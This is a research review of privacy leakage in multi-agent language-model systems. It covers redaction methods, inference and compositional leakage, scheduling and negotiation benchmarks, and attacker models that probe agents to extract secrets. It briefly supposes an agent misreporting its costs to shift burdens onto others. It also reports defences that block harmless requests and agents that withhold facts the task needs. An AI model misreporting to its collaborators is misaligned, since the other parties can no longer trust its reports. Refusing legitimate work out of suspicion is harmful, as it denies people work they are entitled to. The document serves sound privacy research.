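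SlotGuard keeps the parts of a value that help the model use it. For example, it changes the file path `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` to `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. The new path still shows that the file is a PDF in a legal folder, but not whose computer it is on or who it is about. SlotGuard replaces passwords and access keys with fake ones in the same format. Before running a command from the model, the software checks that it issued each placeholder, then puts back the real value.

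Xia and Park compared this with two simpler methods on 200 synthetic tasks. Plain redaction replaced sensitive values with generic labels such as `PATH`. Typed placeholders replaced each value with its category and a unique code, which let the software restore the original, but a file path no longer looked like a file path.

| Model | Success with no redaction | Plain redaction | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
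|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

Some tasks that failed under plain redaction succeeded with typed placeholders, and SlotGuard completed most of the rest. The gap between the two methods suggests that restoring values later isn't enough if the model can't work out how to use the placeholders until then. In a smaller test of 12 tasks, SlotGuard completed ten, but only six when Xia and Park removed either the realistic fake keys or the readable path endings.

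Plain redaction reduced task success far more here than the interceptor did in AgentLeak, where the drop was 4.7 points, mainly because of the choice of tasks. Xia and Park built their tasks around file paths and access keys, and no software can turn the label `PATH` back into a particular file. The 2.5% result applies when nearly every task depends on a masked value, so it doesn't predict the loss for a typical office assistant. The experiment also involved only one agent and its model provider, so it didn't test whether several agents could coordinate using the placeholders.

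*MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, main ICML conference) found a much smaller advantage for placeholders. Its software filters what an agent's remote model sees of a screen. It scores each element from 0 to 10 for sensitivity and for necessity to the task. It then removes elements that score below 1 for necessity and puts placeholders in any remaining elements that score 5 or more for sensitivity. Using placeholders kept 99.3% of the buttons and input fields that the tasks required, compared with 96.5% when the software deleted the sensitive elements. Measured leakage was almost the same, at 10.1% of the unfiltered level with placeholders and 9.9% with deletion.

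This is reasonable evidence that deleting a whole element can remove a button the agent has to press, but poor evidence about the effect of hiding the values inside elements. Yu and colleagues counted an element as preserved even if a placeholder had replaced its contents, and they didn't run the tasks to check whether the agent could finish them. Their leakage measure covers only data irrelevant to the task, so it hardly reflects what the placeholders hide. When they showed the sensitive values in full, measured leakage was still 10.1%.

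### When the recipient needs the true value

Whether a substitute works depends on what the recipient does with the value. If an agent only passes it on, trusted software can restore the original at the last step, as SlotGuard does with access keys. The clinic's billing agent could write NH-70956 in its coverage query, and the interceptor could change it back to NH-48213 on the way to the insurer. The query would work even though the billing agent never saw the real number. The insurer would still see it, and the clinic would have to protect the key that links the two numbers.

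Without that last step, a realistic substitute can be worse than a blank. The insurer's system would reject "[REDACTED]", and someone would notice, but the system might accept NH-70956 and return another patient's coverage.

Restoring the value later doesn't help an agent that has to reason about it. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues mention that if a product code in a question is changed at all, the model answers about a different product. Suppose the clinic adds an agent that checks whether a new medicine is safe for John Smith, who takes sertraline. The placeholder `[DRUG_1]` is as useless to it as a blank. "An antidepressant" is better but still not enough, because different antidepressants interact with different medicines. Another drug's name would have the right format but could lead to a confident and dangerous answer.

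For such cases, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues let the user mark a value that the software should leave unchanged, and they hope to automate this choice. In a multi-agent system, leaving sertraline in the message discloses it to the agent that checks medicines, so the clinic has to decide whether that agent may receive it.

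## How much privacy does redaction deliver?

Redaction reliably removes the words it targets, but it is less reliable at hiding the information they convey. The recipient can sometimes work out a secret from a vaguer phrase, from a pattern in the remaining facts or by combining several messages. Researchers have reported conflicting results on how often this happens.

The software also has to detect a value before it can remove it. When Ogundoyin and Ikram ran blanket redaction on 405 of the AgentLeak scenarios, the share of forbidden values that an unauthorised recipient could read fell from 96.7% to 28.3%. The detector must have missed nearly all of the values that remained readable. An early version of the detector, which relied on patterns and name recognition, caught 85% of values such as names and addresses, but only 36% of values that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as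 a patient's main complaint.

### When the next agent doesn't need the secret

*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tests what redaction achieves when detection is not the problem, by giving the software a list of the exact phrases to remove. The test uses BOUND-Handoff, a set of 36 short scenarios about handoffs, the summaries one agent passes to the next. The scenarios come from seven kinds of office work, including scheduling, human resources and medical administration.

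Each scenario starts with a transcript of about 30 words that mixes facts the next agent needs with private context and a rule about its use. For example, a coordinator needs to know that someone is unavailable at a certain time. The transcript also includes the fact that the person is seeing an immigration lawyer, and an instruction to leave this out of the final note. Wang and colleagues wrote every scenario so that the next agent could do its job without the private part.

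Wang and colleagues tested privacy protections on 12 of the scenarios. For each scenario, one agent wrote a handoff in each of six formats, giving 72 in total. A receiving agent then used each handoff to produce four outputs, such as a short report or a record for auditors, giving 288 outputs per model. The researchers first relied on prompts and formats alone, then repeated the test with software that deleted forbidden phrases from the handoffs before the receiving agent saw them.

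| | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only: outputs with a forbidden phrase | 58 of 288 (20.1%) | 42 of 288 (14.6%) |
| Redaction: outputs with a forbidden phrase | 0 of 288 | 0 of 288 |
| Redaction: outputs that an automated judge flagged for disclosure by meaning | 31 of 288 (10.8%) | 39 of 288 (13.5%) |
| Prompts only: task success | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| Redaction: task success | 99.8% | 99.7% |

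The "prompts only" row covers six formats, not all of which included a privacy instruction. One was a plain summary, and another was a form that the researchers labelled unsafe. Comparing the plain summary with a version that told the agent to keep the handoff minimal is a fairer test of instructions. On GPT-5-mini, each leaked in 8 of 48 outputs. On DeepSeek-R1-32B, the instruction cut leaks from 9 of 48 outputs to none. These numbers come from only 12 scenarios, so the safest conclusion is that an operator can't assume an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

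The zeros for redaction are weaker evidence of privacy than they appear. For each scenario, the software deleted every phrase and known alias on a list, and the test for exact leaks used a list of the same kind. The receiving agent saw only the redacted handoff, so it had almost no way to repeat a listed phrase. An operator would not have such a list, because making one requires knowing every secret in advance.

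Task success stayed near 100% because the software removed nothing that the tasks needed. In Xia and Park's experiment, by contrast, nearly every task depended on a masked value, and almost none succeeded under plain redaction. How much redaction lowers task success depends on how much of the data the task needs is removed.

The hand-written lists also kept the software from deleting useful facts. A general detector that masked every date and name would probably have damaged some of these handoffs, even though they didn't need the private context.

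### Disclosure by meaning

The outputs that the judge flagged contained none of the forbidden phrases but still revealed something about the secret by paraphrasing it or naming its category, which is called semantic leakage. One output left out that someone had lost their job but included a warning not to share "employment status or related details". Another left out a medical condition but described the request as "health related" and mentioned correspondence with a provider.

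Visible blanks can have the same effect. In the clinic's redacted message, "He has █████ and takes █████ for █████" hides the diagnoses, but any reader can tell that the patient has a medical condition and takes something for another. Leaving out the whole sentence would avoid this.

The rate of semantic leakage after redaction is uncertain. The automated judge tended to flag any mention of a sensitive category, so Wang and colleagues put more weight on human reviewers. Two outside annotators reviewed 130 of the redacted outputs and agreed that 10 (7.7%) were leaks. They disagreed about another 27, which would raise the share to 28% if all of them were leaks.

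The annotators' agreement was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.39, compared with at least 0.75 for the experts who chose AgentLeak's allowed sets. The annotators may have disagreed mainly because the question has no single answer. For example, "health related" discloses almost nothing in a message between two agents at a clinic, but in a note to an employee's manager about a schedule change, it may disclose exactly what the employee wanted to keep private.

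These results also don't show how much semantic leakage redaction prevented. The counts of 58 and 42 leaks without redaction include only exact phrases, so they aren't a baseline for the judge's counts of 31 and 39. Redaction clearly made many disclosures vaguer, which has some value because "health related" is less harmful than the name of a disease.

### Inference from what remains

A message can also reveal a secret without mentioning its category. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, describe an agent that shares a user's availability with a coordinator. Removing words such as "medical" may not help, because the pattern of free and busy times can reveal the reason. Suppose an employee's calendar agent sends this redacted summary:

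> Unavailable every Monday, Wednesday and Friday from 7:00 to 12:00, until further notice. Reason: █████.

Patients on haemodialysis, a treatment for kidney failure, typically go to a clinic three times a week for about four hours each time. A colleague who knows this might guess why someone is away on that schedule.

As an invented example, suppose that a company has 10,000 employees, 20 of them are on dialysis, and 12 of those 20 have this pattern in their calendars. Another six employees have the same pattern for other reasons, such as a part-time course. A colleague who guessed "dialysis" for a random employee would be right 0.2% of the time. For an employee whose calendar showed the pattern, the same guess would be right 67% of the time (12 out of 18), even though the software had removed the stated reason.

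A search for forbidden words can't measure this kind of leak. Xu and colleagues instead measure excess inference leakage, which is how much better an attacker guesses a secret from the internal channels than from the public output alone:

excess = Acc(*g*(*Y*, *T*, *Z*) = *S*) − Acc(*g*(*Y*, *Z*) = *S*)

Here *S* is the secret, *Y* is the public output, *T* is the internal record of messages, tool inputs, logs and memory, and *Z* is any public background. The attacker's guess is *g*, and Acc is the share of guesses that are correct. If an attacker guesses the reason for an absence correctly 25% of the time from the final meeting invitation, and 60% of the time after also reading the agents' messages, the excess is 0.35. The 25% is subtracted because the attacker could reach that accuracy without the internal channels.

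Xu and colleagues applied this measure to what they call semantic joins, where an attacker can identify a secret by connecting related facts. The tasks involved procurement, healthcare referrals and staffing, and three small language models acted as attackers. With unprotected messages, the excess was 0.327 for Mistral-7B, 0.542 for Phi-3-mini and 0.673 for Gemma-7B. Redaction reduced the excess but did not eliminate it. It fell to zero for all three models when the agents sent only a short receipt with the result the task needed.

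Gemma-7B gained twice as much advantage as Mistral-7B from the same messages, so the measure depends heavily on the attacker. Xu and colleagues therefore report the largest gain among five attackers in their main experiments. A large gain is good evidence of a leak, but a gain of zero shows only that these attackers failed. All three models are weak by current standards, and a stronger one might do better.

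*Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows* (2026) found an even larger gap between attackers. Given redacted messages, an attacker that worked from their wording improved its score for recovering the private information from 0.261 to a perfect 1.000. The reported gain for Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, was only 0.181. The perfect score suggests that the redacted text for each secret in this test contained a distinctive set of words. Messages in a real office would probably vary more, which would make such an attack harder.

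Even a person's writing style can reveal sensitive information. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports that a language model could infer sensitive demographic attributes from conversational style after all explicit disclosures and named entities had been removed. *Beyond PII* (2025) also reports that Rescriber, a tool for replacing personal identifiers, was ineffective against inference from indirect cues, although preventing such inference is not its main purpose. Both results are for text written by people. An agent that restates a request in its own words probably removes some of the user's style, but one that forwards the original message keeps it.

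### Secrets that no single message contains

In the dialysis example, one message was enough to reveal the secret. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) studies compositional leakage, where someone learns a secret by combining answers that each look harmless.

In the main example, three agents hold different customer records. One matches customer numbers to names, another has their purchases, and the third has their insurance claims. By asking each agent a question, an attacker learns that a customer is named John, that he bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and that he has no diagnosed heart condition. The attacker can then infer that John is checking himself for an undiagnosed heart problem. No agent held that information, so none could have redacted it.

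Masking John's name would help only if the attacker couldn't get it elsewhere. If the same pseudonym replaced his name every time, the attacker could still link the three answers, and would then need only one unmasked message to identify John.

Patil and colleagues tested defences in which agents refuse risky questions, not redaction. They built 119 scenarios that paired harmful combinations with harmless ones, since companies often have good reasons to link records. They gave the attacker a correct plan of which agents to ask and what to ask them, so the results show roughly the most that an attacker of that ability could learn.

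The comparison covered three main approaches. In the baseline, each agent reasoned step by step about the question it received. With the "theory of mind" defence, each agent also estimated what the questioner already knew and what another answer would reveal. With the consensus defence, the agents pooled their records of earlier questions and answers and voted on whether to answer, and a single vote against blocked the question.

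| Model running the agents | Measure | Baseline | Theory of mind | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Harmful combinations blocked | 31.1% | 88.8% | 86.5% |
| | Harmless combinations completed | 68.9% | 57.1% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Harmful combinations blocked | 34.1% | 96.6% | 89.9% |
| | Harmless combinations completed | 65.9% | 52.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | Harmful combinations blocked | 70.5% | 94.2% | 88.0% |
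| | Harmless combinations completed | 63.6% | 61.6% | 66.3% |

For Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the baseline shares of attacks blocked and harmless tasks completed add up to exactly 100%. Harmful combinations therefore succeeded as often as harmless ones, which suggests that the agents weren't telling them apart. An attack counts as blocked whenever the attacker fails to learn the secret, so many of the blocked attacks may have failed for the same ordinary reasons as the harmless tasks, rather than because an agent refused to help.

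The theory of mind defence stopped most attacks, but on two of the models it also lowered success on harmless tasks by 12 to 13 points. Agents that try to guess a questioner's motives will sometimes suspect an innocent questioner. The consensus defence blocked nearly as many attacks without this loss. Its apparent gains of one to four points on harmless tasks are too small to mean much with only 119 scenarios.

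Consensus makes it harder for an outsider to combine the agents' data, but it also exposes more of that data to every agent, which the experiment didn't measure. Agents have to see each other's questions and answers to vote, so the agent that held only purchase records may now see customers' names as well.

### A search that found no reconstruction

Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for this kind of inference in ordinary agent runs and found no confirmed case. They used 485 AgentLeak scenarios and had a language model judge whether an attacker could recover a value using only evidence that did not directly disclose it.

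| Evidence available to the attacker | Cases | Flagged by the judge | Confirmed by manual audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 2,954 | 22 | 0 |
| Two channels together | 3,195 | 25 | 0 |
| Two agents' views together | 172,949 | 503 | 0 |

The judge flagged 550 of the 179,098 cases, and the manual audit rejected them all. In 14 of the 22 flagged single-channel cases, the judge had picked a decoy instead of the true value. Of the 503 flagged two-agent cases, 443 contained no evidence of the true value. In the other 60, one agent's view already contained the value word for word, so the attacker had nothing to reconstruct.

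The number of cases makes the result look stronger than it is. The manual audit covered only cases that the judge had flagged, so it couldn't reveal any reconstruction that the judge had missed. Many cases also came from the same scenarios, so they weren't independent. If we treat the 485 scenarios as the sample, finding no reconstructions is still consistent with reconstruction being possible in a small share of similar scenarios, up to about 0.6%.

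### Why the results disagree

The results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Patil and colleagues showed that a determined attacker can assemble a secret when the pieces exist. Ogundoyin and Ikram found that pieces rarely, if ever, combined to reveal a secret in scenarios that weren't designed for that purpose.

The data probably explains much of the difference. Patil and colleagues split each secret across several agents so that the right combination of answers would reveal it. AgentLeak's data is mostly synthetic, and a randomly generated account number has no connection to a patient's diagnosis or address, so even a capable attacker cannot infer one from the other. Real records contain many connections, such as the one between a patient's medical treatment and absences from work. The risk in a real company is therefore probably higher than Ogundoyin and Ikram's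 zero, but lower than in scenarios where a secret can always be inferred.

Their attacker was also weaker, a passive recipient that read at most two channels or two agents' views and couldn't ask questions. The attacker in Patil and colleagues' experiment could question one agent after another and knew in advance which answers it needed. The passive attacker is a reasonable model of over-sharing between a company's own agents, while the active one is closer to an outsider who has gained control of an agent.

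Finally, the studies defined a successful attack differently. Ogundoyin and Ikram required the attacker to recover the specific withheld value. They also excluded any channel whose meaning already disclosed the value, so a strong hint could count as a direct leak and be left out of the search for reconstructions. Xu and colleagues' measure, excess inference leakage, counts any improvement in guessing, even if the attacker is still often wrong. If a calendar makes a colleague 67% sure that an employee is on dialysis, that would add to excess inference leakage, but Ogundoyin and Ikram might not count it as a reconstruction, because the calendar doesn't establish the diagnosis.

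## What does privacy cost when the task needs the private fact?

Privacy costs little when the sensitive data is incidental to the task, as it was in Wang and colleagues' handoff scenarios.

In other tasks, the private fact determines the right answer. The best time for three busy people to meet depends on whose commitments are easiest to move, and the highest rent a tenant can accept depends on the tenant's budget. Agents that hide such facts may still finish the task but get a worse result, and a simple success rate doesn't measure how good the result is.

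### Three calendars

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each have an agent, and the agents have to find a time for a meeting. Each person has privately rated how disruptive it would be to clear each day's slot, from 0 (already free) to 9 (very disruptive).

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Chloe | 9 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 7 | 12 |

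If the agents share every rating, they choose Tuesday, which has the lowest total. If they share only free/busy times, Monday looks best because only one person is busy. The total is then 9 instead of 5, all of it from Chloe's rating.

The agents could also share coarse levels: low (1–3), medium (4–6) or high (7–9). If they count these as 2, 5 and 8, Monday appears to cost 8 and Thursday 13, while Tuesday and Wednesday tie for lowest at 6. Choosing between the tied days by coin toss gives an average true cost of 6.

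One can measure what the agents learn by counting the calendars they can't yet rule out. Each person starts with 10,000 possible calendars, because each of the four slots has ten possible ratings. Learning that a slot is busy leaves nine possible ratings for it, and learning that it is "low" leaves three.

| What the agents share | Day chosen | Total cost | Calendars still possible for Ana / Ben / Chloe |
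|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ratings | Tuesday | 5 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Free/busy times | Monday | 9 | 729 / 81 / 6,561 |
| Coarse levels | Tuesday or Wednesday | 6 on average | 27 / 9 / 81 |

Sharing free/busy times loses four extra points. Sharing coarse levels instead avoids three of those without revealing anyone's exact ratings, though it still reveals much more than free/busy times do.

Chloe's agent couldn't have fixed the Monday problem alone by sharing her levels. If the others still shared only free/busy times, and the agents counted an unexplained busy slot as 5, Monday's total would appear to be 8 and Tuesday's 12, so they would still choose Monday for its lower total. Ana's and Ben's agents would also have to reveal that Tuesday is easy for them.

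### Scheduling with language models

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a larger version of this problem. Five agents, each with a private calendar of 16 slots, schedule five meetings one after another, with three of the agents in each meeting. They exchange messages and then independently enter the meeting in their calendars. It counts as scheduled only if all three enter it in the same slot and nobody breaks an earlier commitment to the others.

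To ensure every problem has a solution, the generator first picks a hidden slot for each meeting. It then fills the calendars with errands, some of them in the hidden slots, but leaves enough free slots to move those errands to. Some other commitments can't be moved. Google's constraint solver, CP-SAT, finds the optimal schedule, which serves as the standard for the agents.

The solver also measures difficulty. With *T* slots and *M* meetings, there are *T*!/(*T* − *M*)! ways to give each meeting its own slot, or 524,160 in these tests. If *F* of those satisfy every calendar, the difficulty score is

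*d* = *F* / (*T*!/(*T* − *M*)!),

and a lower score means a harder problem.

The test set has 90 problems. In half of them, every errand costs 1 to move. In the other half, each errand costs 1, 2 or 3. The agents see these costs as 1, 10 and 100, because models in pilot runs treated 1, 2 and 3 as roughly equal. Under their instructions, the agents may not share their cost functions but may say in words that a slot is difficult, much like the coarse levels above.

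Besides the share of meetings scheduled, Zou and colleagues report three main measures of quality:

- **Excess cost** is the cost an agent incurred above its cost in the cheapest schedule, counting only meetings that the team managed to schedule.
- **Fairness cost** is |*e* − *ē*|, where *e* is an agent's cost minus its cost in the cheapest schedule, and *ē* is the average of *e* across the team. Lower is fairer.
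- **Leakage** is how far other agents' beliefs about which slots are occupied moved towards the truth, in units of one slot. The agents report these changes after each round, and the researchers subtract an allowance of five slots for necessary communication.

These are the results for the problems with varied costs. For all four measures except the share scheduled, lower is better.

| Model | Meetings scheduled | Excess cost | Fairness cost | Leakage (slots) |
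|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.2% | 0.43 | 0.913 | 12.85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4% | 0.38 | 0.964 | 15.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.5% | 0.59 | 0.721 | 7.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 0.36 | 0.748 | 8.10 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 76.8% | 1.49 | 1.376 | 4.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 0.24 | 0.627 | 3.49 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79.3% | 0.53 | 0.662 | 8.56 |

When all errands cost the same, the models differed less in fairness and excess cost (0.18 to 0.44) and more in the share of meetings scheduled (77.0% to 93.3%).

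Llama 4 Maverick seems to combine the best privacy with the lowest-cost and fairest schedules, but some of its low excess cost may come from failing to schedule the harder meetings. It failed to schedule 23% of its meetings, and excess cost excludes them. Among the runs in which an agent scheduled all its meetings, with both cost settings pooled, 41.9% of Llama's involved some avoidable cost, compared with 19.4% of DeepSeek's.

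### When silence makes a schedule unfair

GPT-5.4 Mini leaked little but had by far the worst fairness and excess cost. To find out why, Zou and colleagues searched the agents' messages for three kinds of statement. GPT-5.4 Mini proposed slots about as often as the other models and reported its availability slightly more often. But it mentioned its own costs or constraints in only 6.3% of messages, compared with 29.2% for the others.

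Its teammates therefore knew when it was busy but not how much each errand mattered. As with Chloe's Monday, a team without that information can't tell whether a slot is a minor inconvenience or a serious burden for one person. The results with equal costs support this explanation. In that setting, teammates know a slot's cost once they know it is busy, and GPT-5.4 Mini's fairness was near the middle of the group.

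The evidence is only a correlation for one model, which may also be worse at scheduling for other reasons. A better test would instruct the same model to mention its costs in some runs and not in others.

Llama leaked even less and had the fairest schedules, so the result does not show that privacy makes schedules unfair. Zou and colleagues conclude that the problem is the kind of information an agent withholds. Their leakage measure covers only whether a slot is occupied, so an agent that has already said it is busy on Monday would add little to its score by saying that its Monday errand is easy to move. People may still consider that information private, in which case the measure understates what a more open agent reveals.

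No agent in these runs revealed the reason for an errand, such as a visit to an eating disorder clinic. An earlier set of 504 games, some with an agent instructed to probe for information, had 35 such disclosures in 36,858 messages. At least in scheduling, agents can mostly keep the sensitive reason private while sharing how hard an appointment is to move.

### What simple protocols achieve

Zou and colleagues also ran four fixed protocols that exchange structured data instead of sentences. These are the results with varied costs:

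| Protocol | What agents send | Meetings scheduled | Excess cost | Fairness cost | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAP | The exact cost of every slot, to one organiser | 100% | 0.32 | 0.665 | 12.40 |
| DSM-Welfare | Scores on a 12-level scale, for up to 12 slots at a time | 99.1% | 0.46 | 0.816 | 23.55 |
| DSM-Private | The same scores, for at most two slots at a time | 48.9% | 2.08 | 1.865 | 0.00 |
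| SD-MAP | Yes or no, for one slot at a time | 63.1% | 3.64 | 1.376 | 0.08 |

The two protocols that shared the most about costs scheduled nearly every meeting at low cost, while the two that shared little did much worse. This fits the three-calendar example, but the protocols also differ in how long they search and whether they move earlier meetings, so hiding costs doesn't explain the whole gap. Yes-or-no answers are enough to find a slot that works, so SD-MAP's many failures must partly have another cause.

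DSM-Welfare's scores leaked more than IMAP's exact costs. For these protocols, leakage measures only what is revealed about whether a slot could work, not how precisely an agent states its cost. DSM-Welfare's organiser also reveals many of its own slots by offering them, while IMAP's organiser reveals only the chosen one. The protocols' leakage figures are calculated differently from the language models' figures, so the two aren't comparable.

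All of these tests assume honest agents. In the three-calendar example, Ben's agent could falsely claim that Tuesday and Wednesday would each cost him 9. The agents would then choose Monday, which saves Ben one point but leaves the group four points worse off. Disclosing costs makes a better schedule possible, but it also lets an agent shift the burden onto others by misreporting.

### Does decentralizing protect privacy?

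Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. In distributed constraint optimization, each agent controls some of the choices, such as when its user attends a meeting, and the agents exchange messages to find the combination with the lowest total cost. Researchers often argued that this approach protects privacy because nobody has to hand a whole calendar to a central computer.

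In *Valuations of Possible States (VPS)*, Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues (2005) tested that argument on a problem with three agents and two meetings. They measured privacy loss by how far each agent could narrow down the others' possible calendars. Zou and colleagues later adapted this idea for their leakage measure.

In the centralized version, two agents send their full calendars to the third. Each of the three people could lose privacy to the other two, so there are six possible losses, and two occur. The average loss is therefore 2/6, or one third. With *N* agents, it is (*N* − 1)/(*N*(*N* − 1)) = 1/*N*.

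Both decentralized algorithms tested mostly did worse. In OptAPO, agents first exchange constraints with the agents they need to coordinate with, and that exchange caused at least four of the six losses. In SynchBB, agents pass running cost totals up and down a chain. Each total lets an agent rule out some of the calendars the others might have. SynchBB's average privacy loss was about 0.45 to 0.9 on most measures.

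*Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Reasoning* (Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues, 2006) concluded that decentralizing alone does not protect privacy better than centralizing. Agents also need to be uncertain about how the others' choices depend on each other, or they can infer each other's private information from the messages. The article also warned that the conclusion can change depending on how privacy loss is measured.

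*Experimental analysis of privacy loss in DCOP algorithms* (Greenstadt, Pearce and colleagues, 2005) found that two newer algorithms, Adopt and DPOP, lost less than half as much privacy as the centralized method on the main measure, under the assumption of fairly simple inference. But when the researchers simulated every possible set of calendars and checked which ones would have produced the observed messages, DPOP's loss was comparable to the centralized method's or worse.

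Decentralizing therefore didn't reliably reduce the average privacy loss. A central agent always learns everyone's full calendar, so all participants have to trust whoever runs it. With the simpler inference, no single agent learned that much in the algorithms Greenstadt and colleagues tested, which matters if the main fear is one untrustworthy or compromised agent. But in OptAPO, which is also decentralized, one of the three agents learned both of the others' calendars.

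Some agents can also lose more privacy than others. In Greenstadt and colleagues' chains, the agent at the top lost no privacy, and the one at the bottom lost the most. Zou and colleagues found a milder imbalance with language models. The first agent to speak about a meeting leaked 4.71 slots, while later speakers leaked 3.78. Speaking first did not measurably reduce cost.

### Three benchmarks, three meanings of a leak

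Unlike scheduling, most joint work has no exact best answer. Three benchmarks test privacy in this kind of work: MAGPIE (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025), PAC-Bench (Park and colleagues) and POLAR-Bench (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). They define success and leakage so differently that their numbers can't be compared directly.

| | MAGPIE | PAC-Bench | POLAR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | 200 negotiations among three to seven agents | 100 joint tasks for two agents with different owners | 7,852 samples in which a user's agent talks to an outside model that probes for information |
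| Success | All agents accept the same proposal within ten rounds | The result meets every requirement | The agent shares the facts that the task needs |
| Leak | A judge model can infer all or part of a private item | A message breaks the owner's privacy rule | A protected fact appears in the conversation |
| Does the other side need the protected fact? | Yes, by design | It needs something useful that the rule permits | Mostly no |

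One MAGPIE negotiation concerns a plan to connect renewable energy to a power grid. The energy company's investor will withdraw unless the connection is ready within 24 months. The other parties could plan around this deadline if they knew about it, but they could also use it to extract concessions.

When their instructions named the facts to protect, agents still leaked 25.0% (GPT-5) to 56.0% (GPT-4) of them. Without those instructions, they leaked 35.1% to 61.4%. Most of these leaks were hints, not full disclosures. The paper's abstract gives GPT-5's rate with explicit instructions as 35.1%, but its results table gives 25.0%.

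The agents rarely reached agreement. GPT-4 did best, reaching consensus in 13.5% of negotiations without explicit instructions and 9.2% with them. Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never reached it. This doesn't show that privacy caused the failures, because Juneja and colleagues didn't run the same negotiations with all the facts shared. Getting up to seven agents with conflicting interests to agree within ten rounds may simply have been too hard for these models.

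Juneja and colleagues also scored how many constraints the final proposal satisfied, whether or not everyone accepted it. Models that leaked more tended to score higher, which the researchers interpret as a tradeoff between privacy and task success. But GPT-5 generally had the best proposals and the lowest leakage, so a more capable model can apparently do better on both.

The larger problem is what MAGPIE counts as a leak. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, criticizes MAGPIE for penalizing the disclosure of each private item without considering who may receive it. MAGPIE therefore counts a leak when an agent tells one trusted partner about the investor's deadline, even if a deal depends on that disclosure. A trusted broker, which Xu and colleagues tried on MAGPIE, could avoid some of these disclosures.

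PAC-Bench gives a clearer estimate of the cost because Park and colleagues compared the same tasks with and without privacy rules. They also removed tasks that the rules made impossible. The results depended strongly on which model started the collaboration:

| Initiating model | Task success without privacy rules | Task success with privacy rules | Task success and no privacy violation |
|---|---|---|---|
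| GPT-5.1 | 81.8% | 71.3% | 54.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.0% | 41.3% | 30.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31.8% | 33.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 39.3% | 46.3% | 18.5% |

The rules lowered task success by about ten points for the two stronger initiators but not for the two weaker ones. The average share of requirements met fell for all four, by 3.1 to 8.4 points. The harm is probably real, but it is less uniform than Park and colleagues suggest in their summary, which says that privacy "substantially" degrades collaboration.

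The agents' failures suggest that better communication could recover some of the loss. In about 35% of sampled cases, an agent described things so vaguely that the other kept asking for clarification. Agents also did better with rules against revealing part of a dataset (privacy scores of 0.58 to 0.69) than with rules that required replacing an exact value with a safe substitute (0.25 to 0.37). Models may therefore be unreliable at converting private costs into coarse levels, which ordinary software can do exactly.

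Privacy results were much better on POLAR-Bench. The best models withheld more than 99% of protected facts, although the weakest small models leaked over half. Some models also withheld facts the task needed. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, withheld about 98% of protected facts but shared only 75% of the needed ones. GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 did well on both measures, and Zheng and colleagues infer that the tradeoff between protecting private facts and sharing needed ones "is not fundamental".

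That conclusion holds for most of their tasks, but not when the task needs the private fact. POLAR-Bench divides the facts in each document into those the task needs, those the agent must protect, and irrelevant ones. No fact is in two groups, so an agent can score 100% on both privacy and utility. One of the five types of privacy policy does create a conflict, for example when the task is to find the best job candidate but the policy forbids the agent from sharing the deciding fact. Even then, the utility score counts the permitted facts the agent shared and doesn't measure whether the other side chose the right candidate.

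The privacy scores may also overstate how well the facts were protected, because they rely on matching the text of those facts, which can miss a paraphrase or an inference.

### When the recipient can use the fact against you

Ana's agent would use Chloe's ratings to find a time that suits everyone, but a landlord's agent could use a tenant's budget to negotiate a higher rent. Suppose the tenant would pay up to $1,500 a month, the landlord would accept $1,300, and they would normally settle on $1,400. If the landlord's agent learns the tenant's limit, it can hold out for $1,500. The disclosure costs the tenant $100 a month, even if no regulator would call it a privacy breach.

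The tenant's own agent still needs the budget to decide which offers to refuse, so an interceptor should control what the agent sends to the landlord, not hide the figure from the agent.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, studied this kind of disclosure, which they call exploitable information leakage. In one rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 revealed the user's budget and lease constraints. To measure such leaks, the researchers show the conversation to an opponent model that has no access to the user's private record. A judge then scores how well the opponent recovered each private fact. The leakage score is

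*L* = Σ*wᵢsᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*,

where *sᵢ* is how fully the opponent recovered fact *i*, from 0 to 1, and *wᵢ* is its severity, from 1 to 3. If a tenant has a budget of severity 3, a moving deadline of severity 2 and a pet of severity 1, and the opponent learns only the budget, *L* is 3/6, or 0.5.

A separate utility score measures how far the reply advanced the user's goal without making concessions. The researchers then trained three small models against an opponent, using the utility score minus half the leakage as the reward.

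| Model | Utility | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.8% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.0% | 19.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 58.1% | 37.0% |
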